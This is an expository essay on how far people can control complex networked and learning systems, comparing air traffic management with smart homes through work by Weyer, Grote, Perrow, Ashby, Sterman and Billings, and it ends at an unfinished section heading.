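# The limits of human control over complex networked and learning systems: air traffic management and pervasive computing

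## Air traffic management, pervasive computing and the meaning of control

Air traffic management plans and guides flights, from the timetables that airlines settle months ahead to the instructions that keep aircraft apart minute by minute. Pervasive computing, also called ubiquitous computing, puts networks of small computers that sense and act into everyday objects and places; its present form is the Internet of Things. The two share little machinery, but the sociologist Johannes Weyer (2005), in *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems*, treated both as hybrid systems, in which people and machines both make decisions. The main difference is that air traffic management has trained operators and strict rules, while a connected home usually has neither. Both raise the question of how far a person can control a technical system that is growing more connected, less predictable and, in some cases,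 able to learn.

An air traffic controller instructs the aircraft in one volume of airspace, called a sector, and keeps them apart. Cruising aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controllers call this minimum distance separation, and they call a predicted breach of it a conflict. In a routine case, one aircraft needs to climb while a second crosses its path higher up. Climbing straight through the second aircraft's level would create a conflict, so the controller clears the first aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below the second. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a technique that NATS, the British air traffic provider, teaches beginners, which is to make sure each instruction leaves the aircraft safely apart even if the controller never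 gives another. The controller could also turn the second aircraft to pass behind the first, which could then climb without stopping.

Suppose a householder finds the living room two degrees cooler on a winter morning than at the same hour the day before. Nobody has touched the heating. The cause might be a sensor that registered an open window, a change in the electricity tariff, or new software that the manufacturer sent overnight, but the householder has no easy way to tell.

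### Who decides in air traffic management, and how far ahead

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides collision prevention into three layers: strategic conflict management (planning), separation provision (sector control) and collision avoidance (a last-resort device on board the aircraft).

Planning starts with timetables. At a crowded airport, an airline needs a slot, which is permission to land or take off at a given time. Airlines settle their slots with airport coordinators at a conference about five months before each season. IATA, the airlines' trade association, holds the conference in June for the northern winter and in November for the following summer. According to Slotcoordination's *IATA Slot Conference*, about 1,200 delegates attend, representing some 230 airlines and 100 airports. They meet in one place because a change at one airport forces a change at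 another.

Flow planning, the next stage, is meant to keep any sector from receiving more traffic than its controllers can handle. In Europe it is done by the Network Manager, a function of the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL, and by flow managers who represent the individual control centres. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) divides the work by time. Seven or more days ahead, planners look for large disturbances such as air shows, sports events and military exercises. Over the last six days they compare expected traffic with expected capacity and publish a daily plan, which they adjust on the day for problems such as storms and staff shortages. They first try to find more capacity, for instance by splitting a busy sector in two. If they cannot find enough, they restrain traffic by giving individual flights later departure times. They negotiate most of this with airlines,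 airports and the military. If the parties cannot agree on a restriction, the local flow manager decides for the local area, while the Network Manager remains responsible for measures that affect several areas, such as rerouting.

Within a sector, the horizon shrinks to minutes. Two controllers usually share the work. A planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary, and an executive controller talks to the pilots. *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists software look-ahead times of up to 20 or 30 minutes for the planning controller and five to eight minutes for the executive controller. These times roughly indicate how far ahead each controller works. A separate alarm covers the last one or two minutes before aircraft lose separation.

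The underlying calculation can be very simple. In a worked example from SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, one aircraft would trail another by 20 nautical miles if they flew at equal speed, but it is 60 knots faster. It therefore gains one nautical mile a minute. After 15 minutes the gap is down to the 5-mile minimum and still shrinking, so the controller has to act. Carvell and colleagues describe software that predicts flight paths and flags conflicts without proposing a remedy, whereas SKYbrary mentions versions that suggest a turn. In both cases the controller chooses and gives the instruction.

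The last layer is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in the cockpit, which tells pilots to climb or descend some 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. In *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), ICAO pressed states to ensure that pilots follow such an advisory even against a controller's instruction. So as the time available shrinks, fewer people have a say, from a conference hall of people to a pair of controllers to a flight crew under orders to comply.

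### Computers that go unnoticed

The connected home is governed by nothing so orderly, and its founding idea was that people should not have to attend to it. Mark Weiser set out the programme in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), while working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Weiser saw the personal computer as a passing stage, because it forced people to concentrate on the machine and its jargon instead of on their task. "The most profound technologies are those that disappear," Weiser wrote. The model was writing, since a practised reader takes in a street sign without noticing the act of reading. Electric motors had also receded from notice. Factories once ran dozens of machines from one engine through shafts and pulleys, but by the time Weiser wrote, the shop manual of a typical car listed 22 motors, and drivers had no reason to think about any of them.

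Weiser counted the labels, notes, clocks and controls in a typical room and arrived at a goal of hundreds of computers per room. Thermostats, light switches, stereos and ovens already contained computers in 1991. Weiser proposed connecting them and letting each one detect its location, which would allow them to adapt usefully without any artificial intelligence. In one scene, an alarm clock that recognizes only the words "yes" and "no" senses that its owner, Sal, is stirring and asks whether she wants coffee. Weiser also warned that a single rogue device could record everything that happened in a room, and that it might be impossible even to find all the computers there, let alone switch them off together.

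For two decades much of this stayed in laboratories. *Designing Controllable Accountabilities of Future Internet of Things Applications* (Boos and Grote, 2012) still described Internet of Things applications as mostly prototypes and visions, with goods that report their own movements through a supply chain as a leading example. Households now buy connected thermostats, lamps and door locks. Offices adjust light and ventilation to the number of people present, and cars exchange data with their makers and with traffic services, much as Weyer expected in 2005.

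The analogy with writing leaves out a difference, though. People read a street sign without noticing the letters because they have mastered reading, and they can stop and look at the letters if they want to. When a heating system follows rules its owner has never seen, it goes unnoticed because the rules are hidden, and paying attention does not reveal them. Sal's clock asks before it makes coffee, whereas the heating in the opening example acted without asking.

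### Three conditions of control

The householder lacks control, which Boos and the work psychologist Gudela Grote define as a person's ability to influence a process towards an intended outcome. Control requires transparency, predictability and sufficient influence. Transparency and predictability concern the person's understanding of the system. Influence requires both the means (tools, resources, time) and the authority to decide.

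Transparency is good for the controller. Radar shows where each aircraft is, and flight strips, which are paper in training, record the instructions already given. The controller cannot see into the cockpit, but the procedure rarely requires it. The householder sees a temperature and perhaps an icon, but not which sensor, rule or company produced the change.

The controller's advantage in predictability comes more from technique than from foresight. No one knows exactly how fast the aircraft will climb, but the exact rate does not matter for safety because the aircraft has to stop 1,000 feet below the other one. The householder has no equivalent technique. Weyer illustrates the problem with a car that slows to 40 km/h outside a kindergarten one day and to 30 the next, and that advertises a pizza only on the first day. People learn by forming a plan, watching it fail and correcting it. If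 their surroundings change for reasons they cannot discover, they learn nothing from a failed plan. A householder who turns the heating up each evening and finds a different result each morning has the same problem.

The difference in influence between the two cases is less obvious. The controller can issue mandatory instructions by radio but has little time, and in the final seconds before a possible collision the collision-avoidance advisory takes precedence. The householder has plenty of time and unlimited authority over the home, but may lack the means to change the heating. Weyer expected the heating lever to disappear along with the keyboard. Where it has, or where the next software update will undo the setting, the householder's authority brings little influence over the room.

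### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of control that began in the debate on autonomous weapons. It applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines, whereas Grote's conditions apply to a particular person. The paper starts from the point that someone can be part of a process without controlling it, as when a person presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

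The first is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Had those reasons or facts been different, the system would have behaved differently in the appropriate way. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers noticed that it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A thermostat can fail in the same way if it responds to movement, when the reason for heating a room is that somebody is in it. If it lowers the heating whenever a motion sensor registers nothing, it saves money for a family that is out, but it also cools the room of someone lying ill in bed.

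The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Control fails if programmers know a machine's limits but assume that its users will answer for it, while the users accept responsibility but overrate the machine. Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier failure. In an aviation example, a pilot ought to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will allow what duty may require. A pilot who neglects this check and is later locked into a collision is responsible for the neglect. If the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may lie with the designers or with others who let the pilot down.

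This extends Grote's definition by allowing control to rest with people who are absent at the time, such as engineers or legislators, and by making the quality of control partly a moral matter. Because of the moral element, two people can agree on every fact about the heating and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons, since one is thinking of the occupant's comfort and the other of the grid operator's wish to cut demand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and they leave open how reliably a system has to respond to the relevant reasons. Allowing absent people to hold control matters more for operators, because a system could satisfy tracking and tracing through its designers while the person on duty has neither the understanding nor the influence that Grote requires. Whether that person should then answer for the outcome is a separate and disputed question.

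### Complexity, uncertainty and learning

Discussions of lost control often conflate three properties that cause different problems. A system is complex when it has so many interacting parts that people struggle to follow the effects of a change. An air traffic controller who turns one aircraft to let another climb may disrupt the crossing point agreed with the next sector, so that a colleague there has to replan. In a home, one rule may shut off the heating when a kitchen window is open, and a second may treat the lack of heating as a sign that everyone has left and turn off the lights. Each rule is fixed and knowable, but their combined effects are hard to predict.

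Uncertainty is missing knowledge about the present or the future, and even a simple system can involve a lot of it. For example, SKYbrary warns against relying on radar tracks alone to predict conflicts when an aircraft is climbing or descending, because its ground speed may change by more than 100 knots. In the home, the time when the last family member will return is similarly uncertain.

A system learns when data change its behaviour without anyone rewriting its rules. Carvell and colleagues tested a program called Hawk that keeps simulated aircraft apart using rules drawn from interviews with experts. Hawk does not learn, however elaborate those rules become. Other researchers have tried the same task with deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. In the home, a thermostat learns when it infers a family's routine from past adjustments. It matters whether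 a system stops learning before it enters service, which leaves a frozen model, or continues to learn in use.

Complexity mainly weakens transparency, and uncertainty weakens predictability. Learning can weaken both, and if a system keeps learning while in use, the user's knowledge of it also goes out of date. These problems need different remedies. A better weather forecast, for example, reduces uncertainty about an aircraft's climb but doesn't make the household's tangled rules easier to understand.

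### Three views of the human role

As automation takes on more of a task, the person's work becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals for the automation, monitoring it and intervening when needed. Airline pilots work this way whenever the autopilot is on. Air traffic controllers mostly do not yet, since Carvell and colleagues still describe the controller's task as manual. The owner of a connected thermostat also supervises automation, but without training and usually without thinking of it as supervision.

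Researchers disagree about how to respond to this change. Grote and Weyer hold that control is eroding and that accountability should move with it towards those who design and run the systems. Accountability here means the expectation that someone will explain an outcome, answer for it or bear its legal consequences. *Beyond human-centred automation* (Grote, Weyer and Stanton, 2014) addresses this problem in multi-layered networks. Defenders of human-centred automation reply that good design can keep people in charge. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, by Følstad, Engen and colleagues, reports cases, including air traffic management, in which automation may strengthen what people can do. A third view is that machines should take over decisions that people are too slow to make. NASA has outlined how operators could gain authorisation to use automated conflict management as their sole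 means of separating aircraft.

Much of the disagreement among the three camps is about facts. They disagree about how many aircraft or machines one person can supervise, whether someone who has only been watching can take over when automation fails, and whether operators can stop a fault from spreading through a network. They also disagree about how much control people really have in homes full of connected devices, and whether learning makes a system harder to control. Evidence alone will not settle the remaining question of who should answer for an outcome that the operator could not prevent.

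## The view that control is eroding and accountability should follow it

In 2011 Grote and Weyer organised a workshop on control and accountability in highly automated systems. It was part of the NeTWork series, and the French Foundation for an Industrial Safety Culture paid for most of it. *Control and accountability in highly-automated systems* (Marsden, 2011) summarises for decision-makers what practitioners and academics from several disciplines discussed there. Three years later, Grote and colleagues wrote an editorial on the subject for the journal *Ergonomics*, this time considering networks in which many people and machines interact. They worried that operators are still held accountable for what automated systems do but increasingly lack control over them.

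Grote's 2009 chapter on the limits of control, *Die Grenzen der Kontrollierbarkeit komplexer Systeme*, starts from a premise shared with defenders of human-centred automation, who want automation to support a person with authority over the system. People remain responsible for how a system works, however automated it is, so the operator needs to be in control of it. Grote doubts that designers can always provide that control. The problem is partly of their own making, because developers who see people mainly as a source of error leave operators too little understanding and influence to do the job well, which turns them into a real risk. But Grote also thinks that some systems have grown too complex for anyone to control entirely, so an employer who holds an operator accountable for everything such a system does is asking for the impossible.

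*Liability and automation* (2011), a paper from the first research conference of SESAR, Europe's air traffic modernisation programme, found that liability in European air traffic law depends almost exclusively on what pilots and controllers do or fail to do. Yet new devices had taken over some of their tasks and turned others into supervision, and the paper argued that the law should reflect this change. The argument is stronger for pilots than for controllers, whose work is still mostly manual.

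### Tight coupling and unexpected interactions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow sought to explain why people lose control of some systems. He singled out two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. Coupling is tight when one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack in which to stop or try something else. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others from working. In systems with both properties, Perrow expected small failures to combine occasionally into an accident, however careful everyone was.

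At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves shut. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then failed to close. A lamp in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators did not know that the reactor was losing coolant. Another instrument led them to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The operators had plenty of influence over the plant but lacked transparency, and the damage went on while they tried to work out what was happening.

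Perrow argued that such a system makes two demands that an organisation cannot fully meet together. Because its interactions are complex, people on the spot must be free to improvise. But because it is tightly coupled, they must also respond quickly, with rehearsed actions that the centre has laid down in advance.

Weyer used Perrow's style of analysis on the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in which a controller and TCAS gave one crew opposite instructions. Perrow, however, thought air traffic control had done rather well at loosening the coupling in its own system, partly by keeping different kinds of traffic apart. The NATS technique of making every instruction safe on its own also loosens coupling, on a small scale, because a delay or a lost radio call then does little harm. So coupling is partly a choice, and a network does not have to become more tightly coupled just because it grows.

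### Requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave the limits of control a mathematical form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby's law of requisite variety compares the number of different disturbances that can hit a system, V(D), with the number of different responses that its regulator has, V(R). The regulator may be a person, a device or anything else that tries to keep the outcome steady. V(O) is the number of different outcomes that remain when the regulator chooses as well as possible. Provided that any single response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances,

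V(O) ≥ V(D) / V(R).

Ashby summarized the limit on control as "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose sun, cooking and visitors can warm a room by any whole number of degrees from one to twelve, and a cooling unit has three settings, which remove one, five or nine degrees. Without cooling, the room can end up at twelve temperatures. A householder who always picks the best setting can reduce these to four, which are the target and one, two or three degrees above it. Since 12 / 3 = 4, no way of choosing among the three settings can produce fewer than four outcomes. Base-2 logarithms turn the division into a subtraction, in which about 3.6 bits of disturbance minus 1.6 bits of response leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

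This limit assumes that the householder knows which disturbance has occurred. Someone who cannot tell whether today's disturbance is worth two degrees or eleven will do worse. The law gives a reason to worry about connected systems, because each new connection can bring in disturbances from outside, such as a tariff change or an overnight update, without giving the householder another setting to choose. Nobody can use the law to calculate the size of the problem in a real control room, because nobody can list all the disturbances there. The law shows only that a regulator with a fixed set of responses must eventually do worse if the disturbances keep multiplying.

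### When a failed plan teaches nothing

People could keep up with change by learning new responses, but Weyer thinks that adaptive surroundings also prevent this. Weyer gives the example of a driver whose speed limit and pizza offer change from one day to the next. In a stable world, the driver might fail to get a pizza after work because the restaurant sells no takeaways after seven in the evening, and would come earlier the next day. In an adaptive world, the offer disappears without explanation. The speed limit may be lower because children are putting on a play for their parents, or because a cat has set off the sensors. The driver cannot find out the reason for either change, and so cannot learn what to do differently.

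Weyer goes further and argues that such systems work by sparing people the failures they would learn from. The systems arrange a seemingly perfect world by rules that the user neither knows nor understands. Weyer calls this the "preventive avoidance of learning".

Trust suffers too, because people can pursue a goal only if they have some idea how others will behave. Weyer's real-world example is the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, which introduced dynamic pricing in December 2002 and withdrew it the following July. According to Weyer, passengers were used to reliable prices, and many stayed away once they no longer knew what to expect.

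The railway example is weaker evidence of eroding control than it seems. Airlines have varied their fares for decades, and many passengers have learned that booking early is usually cheaper, even though they cannot predict a particular fare. People can adapt to changing surroundings by learning the rule behind the changes, unless the rule is hidden or changes just as fast. Weyer's thought experiment assumes a driver who cannot learn the rule, so it cannot show how many real drivers or householders are in that position.

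### Experiments with slow and opaque systems

Psychologists have used simulations to study how people manage systems whose workings are hidden and whose responses are delayed. In the best-known study, Dietrich Dörner and colleagues made 48 people, one at a time, mayor of Lohhausen, an imaginary town of about 3,500 inhabitants simulated by a computer model with some 2,000 linked variables. Each mayor governed for ten simulated years, over eight two-hour sessions, without seeing the equations. Some left the town prosperous and others ruined it, and intelligence tests did not predict which. In *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner reported that the successful mayors made more decisions and more often asked why things happened, while the unsuccessful ones jumped from one problem to the next. Because some people did control the town, the results only partly support the claim that complexity defeats control.

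Delay seems to do more consistent harm. In a study by Berndt Brehmer and Robert Allard (1991), participants acted as a fire chief sending units to fight a simulated, spreading forest fire. Participants did markedly worse when the units' reports arrived late. They could have made up for some of the delay by leaving more decisions to the units, which had fresher information, but they did not.

The clearest numbers come from the beer game, which John Sterman analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player receives orders from the customer's side of the chain, ships what is in stock and decides how much to order from the next link up or, at the factory, how much to brew. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what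 customers buy. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case on back order costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

That one change threw the chain into disorder. Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players. Orders swelled at every link and peaked at an average of 32 cases a week at the factory, so an increase of four cases at the shop became an increase of 28. Stocks ran out, backlogs built up, and then beer that nobody needed any more began to arrive. The average team ran up costs of $2,028 over 36 weeks, while a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have cost $204.

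Sterman found that a formula of this kind accounted for most of the players' decisions:

order = expected demand + a × (target − current stock − b × beer already on order).

Here *a* is the share of a shortfall the player tries to make up each week, and *b* is the share of the beer already on order the player takes into account, so a player who accounts for all of it has a *b* of 1. The average *b* was 0.34, which means players behaved as if about two thirds of the beer on its way to them did not exist, and ordered it again. Someone who turns the heating up a second time while the radiators are still warming makes much the same mistake. Afterwards, few players thought their own decisions had caused the trouble, and most assumed that customer demand had swung up and down.

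Controllers have years of training and can telephone the next sector, whereas the rules of the beer game forbid players to talk to each other. The game has only four links and one simple disturbance, so it is still good evidence for one part of the argument, that delay and missing information can defeat people even in a small system without automation. It is not evidence that control is eroding, because it involves no comparison between older and newer technology.

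### Moving accountability to designers and operating organisations

Grote proposes that designers assume nobody can fully control a complex system, and that people stop pretending otherwise. Operators should get systematic information about where their control ends, and should be accountable only up to that point. Accountability beyond it should pass to the designers, the organisations that run the system and the regulators that permit it.

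The argument is partly about fairness, but much of it is about incentives. A manufacturer that can blame the operator after every accident has little reason to make its system easier to control. Boos and Grote expect that a manufacturer held accountable for accidents will give the operator better means of control. If they are right, some of the accountability could then justifiably return to the operator.

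Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, restate the principle for systems that learn. Control enables people to bring about good outcomes, and accountability motivates them to do so. If one party has control and another is accountable, the accountable party cannot prevent harm, even though it has a reason to, and the party in control has no such reason. In support, Grote and colleagues cite a finding by Hall and colleagues (2006) that accountability causes less stress in people who have more say over their own work, and a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which reported that accountability reduces bias in decisions only if the decision-makers understand the bias. Both suggest that accountability without control does little good. Neither tests the remedy's assumption that systems become safer when designers have to answer for them.

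Developers may not have control either. Grote and colleagues concede that developers often cannot predict how a complex learning system will behave, and they warn against simply shifting blame to them from users. Developers can sometimes compensate, for instance by restricting the conditions in which the system may operate. If senior managers push them to work at the edge of what they can control, accountability should move up again, to the managers.

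Weyer is less hopeful that any arrangement will work. A network of simple devices, each following its own rules, can solve problems that none could solve alone, but it can also behave in ways that nobody wanted, and there may be no obvious place to intervene. Weyer draws on Gene Rochlin's *Trapped in the Net* (1998) to warn that central supervision has its own risks. Rochlin described how organisations used networked computers to direct local units in ever finer detail, which removed the slack that people need when something unexpected happens. Weyer calls this a "double trap", because systems left to organise themselves may get out of control, while tightly controlled systems leave people no room to organise themselves or to learn.

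The trap matters for Grote's remedy of moving accountability upwards. An organisation that must answer for everything its network does has a strong reason to watch its operators closely and prescribe what they do. If it did so, the operators would have even less control.

### Counterfeit medicines in two pharmacies

Boos and Grote turned the principle into a procedure for designers to use while a system is still a prototype. It distinguishes three sides of accountability. *Visibility* is the demand that people show what they have done, so that others can do their own part. *Responsibility* covers the duties that come with a role. *Liability* means having to answer under a law, regulation or contract.

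The procedure has seven steps. The designers compare the present work with the planned work and write out the plan action by action, including common deviations. They list everyone involved and what each person must answer for, first in the planned work and then in the surrounding workplace, with its existing rules and duties. They then check whether each person has the transparency, predictability and influence to meet each demand, and whether the demands on one person conflict. If a person lacks enough control or faces conflicting demands, the designers can change the demand, give the person more control, pass the demand to someone else, automate it or move it to another point in the work. The people affected then discuss the options.

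The test case was a system for detecting counterfeit medicines that two pharmacies were trying out. Each package carried a unique number in a radio chip or a printed code, which employees could scan to find out at once whether the product was genuine. Boos and Grote interviewed two developers, two industry partners, two pharmacy supervisors and eight assistants.

One problem was that the assistants did not know what to do after an alarm. They had a new duty to check products, but were unsure whether the system would report a suspicious package or they had to. Some would have sent it back to the wholesaler, others to the manufacturer or even to a government body. Designers could give the assistants more control by telling them the next step. Designers could also have the system stop until a designated person restarted it. Boos and Grote thought the pharmacist suitable for this role because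 the pharmacist already supervises the work. Someone far away would be a poor choice because they could not make sure that anyone handled the package safely.

Deciding where to do the check was harder. Everyone agreed that scanning a medicine as the customer received it made sense for security. But the pharmacists and assistants feared that an alarm at the counter would damage the customer's trust over a mistake made by someone else, perhaps the wholesaler. They wanted to scan deliveries in the back office, where they felt more in control. European regulators were leaning towards scanning at the counter, and since 2019 EU rules have required pharmacies to verify most prescription medicines when they supply them to the public.

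The method also revealed a visibility problem, because scanning every sale could show manufacturers how fast each product sold, which the pharmacies wanted to keep private. A subtler problem involved liability. If the law required the scan, pharmacists might concentrate on what the system could prove and miss signs of tampering on a package with a genuine chip.

This list is useful to have before anyone installs the system, and an ordinary technical trial might well have missed most of it. It is unclear whether the method leads to better systems, because Boos and Grote tried it on one project, in which Boos took part, and did not follow the pharmacies over the longer term. They also accept that more control will not settle a conflict of interests, and the dispute about the counter was largely a conflict of this kind. Deciding whom to include was also difficult, because even this modest system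 involved manufacturers, wholesalers, customs officers, police and, on the researchers' list, counterfeiters.

### Teams, tools and improvisation

A good objection to the argument's use of Ashby's law is that the law limits every regulator, but a regulator need not be one person. Suppose the warm room also has a blind with four positions, which keep out zero, one, two or three degrees. The cooling unit and the blind together offer 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, enough to bring the room exactly to its target every time. If one person works the unit and another works the blind, neither has enough responses alone, but together they do if they coordinate.

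In air traffic management, flow planners limit how many aircraft enter a sector, and fixed cruising levels prevent many conflicts, so fewer disturbances reach the controllers. A second controller and conflict-detection software then increase what the first controller can handle. The traffic can therefore be under control even if no individual could manage it alone.

People have also long run power grids and railways without any one person understanding the whole system. STEPS Centre's *When ignorance does more than you think* describes how control-room operators in large infrastructures put options together at the last moment when conditions become volatile, in effect redesigning inadequate technology while it is running. Weyer, who supplies evidence for both sides, reports Rochlin's similar view that self-coordinating organisations can handle the unexpected because their members have trained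 for crises.

Grote and Weyer can accept most of this. Grote claims that control is partial, which is compatible with a great deal of skilled improvisation. If the real regulator is a team with its tools, procedures and staffing, then the organisation that chose those things has more control over the outcome than the individual controller on duty, which is a reason to move accountability to the organisation. The operators in the STEPS Centre account are making up for poor technology, but that hardly excuses its designers.

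Tools also add to a person's repertoire of responses only if the person can direct them or at least predict what they will do. If the electricity company's software moves the blind when the householder neither requested nor expected it, the householder has another disturbance to deal with and no new way to respond.

The reply works less well for the claim that control is eroding. Operators' tools and teams have grown along with the networks, and neither Perrow's accidents nor the simulated worlds show which has grown faster. One can agree with Grote that operators answer for too much without believing that they ever had more control than they have now.

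## The view that good design can keep people in charge

Grote would reduce operators' responsibility to match what they can control. Defenders of human-centred automation also want the two to match, but they would do it by building systems that operators can control. The idea owes most to Charles Billings, a former NASA flight surgeon who had helped to create the agency's confidential reporting scheme for aviation incidents. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) proposed guidelines for airliner cockpits, and *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) extended them to air traffic management.

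### What Billings asked of a design

Billings did not object to automation itself. After airliners began to carry ground-proximity warnings in 1975, crews flew far fewer sound aircraft into the ground. But a new kind of accident had appeared, in which crews and automation worked badly together. At Detroit and at Dallas, crews apparently failed to check before take-off that they had configured the aircraft correctly, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them also failed. The warning was meant to back up the crew's own checks, but Billings suspected that years of dependable service had led pilots to rely on such devices first.

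In another of these accidents, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot kept the wings level with larger and larger corrections, and the crew did not notice that it was close to its limit. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* borrowed Billings's approach for power plants, on the grounds that cockpit automation had induced errors, especially in pilots who did not fully understand its modes.

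In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker set out what the approach requires for controllers. Controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so they must remain in command of the traffic. To do that, they have to take an active part and know what is going on. Since automation now does some of the work, they must also be able to monitor it, which is possible only if it behaves predictably. The automation should monitor the controllers in turn, and each must know what the other intends.

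When software suggests turns to resolve conflicts, an informed controller can see which two aircraft are projected to meet, and where. The software is predictable if it makes similar suggestions in similar traffic and never changes mode without notice. A controller who overrules it must be able to change the plan it works from, as well as reject the suggestion. If the controller sends an aircraft right instead of left, the software must update its plan to match, or its next suggestion will work against the controller.

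Dekker, who was Billings's research assistant in the 1990s, recalls how Billings used the principle against Free Flight, a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes. Its supporters accepted that controllers could not spot every conflict among random routes and would have to rely on automation. Billings objected that everyone would still hold the controller responsible, and that responsibility without full authority is indefensible.

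Grote also accepts that principle. It rules out leaving things as they are, but it doesn't show that designers can always give controllers real control. Under Free Flight, a controller might have had the formal right to intervene and still have missed the conflict.

Billings later traced the main problems of aviation automation to its complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. Designers can considerably reduce opacity by making the automation show more of what it is doing, and autonomy by letting it do less on its own. Complexity and coupling are harder to reduce because they come partly from the traffic and the other systems in the network, which no single designer controls.

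### Control as a joint achievement

Resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with unforeseen events, puts less weight on who is in command. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two of its founders, argued in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005) that people and their machines form one system, which should be judged by whether it keeps the process in its intended state.

Hollnagel treats control as a matter of degree. In the strategic mode, people look well ahead and weigh competing goals. In the tactical mode, they follow a known procedure. In the opportunistic mode, they react to whatever stands out, and in the scrambled mode, they act almost at random. People move down this scale as time runs short and events become harder to predict. A tool that gives a controller five more minutes' warning of a conflict can therefore improve control even though it does some of the controller's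 calculations.

Woods and Matthieu Branlat applied this thinking to multi-layered networks in *Hollnagel's Test* (2010), and a year later described three basic patterns in which adaptive systems fail. In the first, decompensation, a system absorbs growing disturbances until it has no capacity left to respond, then collapses suddenly, as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 did. In the second, parts of a system work at cross-purposes. A sector might hold traffic back to protect itself and overload its neighbour. In the third, the system keeps following an outdated plan, such as a set of reroutes around a storm that has since moved. All three are hard to see from inside one sector, so somebody has to monitor spare capacity across the network as well as current traffic flow.

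The argument relies on people to adapt when plans fail. On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, for the first time ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. According to the *9/11 Commission Report* (2004), about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident. This is impressive evidence that controllers and crews can improvise on a large scale, although the task got easier with every aircraft that landed. Losing radar while the traffic stayed in the air would be a harder test.

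Joint control fits awkwardly with Billings's view. If control belongs to the whole system, that system may work well even when the controller on duty does not command it in any strong sense.

Følstad and colleagues studied such systems in three case studies of air traffic management, emergency management and crowd evacuation. They asked how increasing automation affects human agency, which is roughly what people can do and bring about in a network. They found that automation may strengthen human agency through shared responsibility and the allocation of tasks between people and machines, and that it can be a precondition for new ways of working. In an evacuation, for instance, staff who no longer have to work out where the crowd is could spend their time deciding where to send it.

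This is good evidence against the idea that human and machine agency always trade off, since a few counterexamples are enough to refute it. But we can learn little from it about how often automation strengthens human agency, and it leaves open whether the people gained control in Grote's sense. A live map lets evacuation staff do more, but it may not help them tell when the map is wrong.

### Devices that can explain themselves

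Billings wrote for professionals, who can learn in training how a system behaves. Householders get no training, so the device itself has to make its behaviour clearer. In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards argued that context-aware systems, which sense their surroundings and act on what they infer, must be able to show users what information they have, how they obtained or inferred it, and what they are doing in response. They called this intelligibility.

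Bellotti and Edwards argued that the most important parts of a situation are often human ones, such as what someone intends or how two people get on, and that a system cannot reliably sense these. A motion sensor, for example, may report an empty house when somebody is ill in bed. Since designers cannot remove such mistakes, Bellotti and Edwards wanted users to be able to catch them. A system should show people what it can currently do and how it has interpreted the situation. It should show them what an action will do before they take it, and afterwards show them what they have done. If it shares information about people, it should disclose who is receiving it and what they are doing. It should also let the user decide, especially where interests conflict.

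How far it should defer depends on how much doubt there is about what the user wants:

- With slight doubt, the system may act, but it must offer an effective way to correct the action.
- With significant doubt, it must ask for confirmation first.
- With no real basis for a guess, it must offer the available choices.

In Weiser's scenario, Sal's alarm clock follows the middle rule by asking whether she wants coffee. The heating that left a living room two degrees cooler did not meet even the lightest of the three rules, because the householder could not tell what to correct. An intelligible thermostat might show that it lowered the heating at 6.40 because the kitchen sensor registered an open window, and provide a button to restore the old setting.

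Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a context-aware system at work, with different types of explanation, and then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system had behaved as it did improved both understanding and trust. But the participants were studying a single system because an experimenter had asked them to. At home, the lights may go out because of how three devices from three manufacturers interact, and a correct explanation of each device's own rule might not reveal that cause.

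### SMART in American airspace

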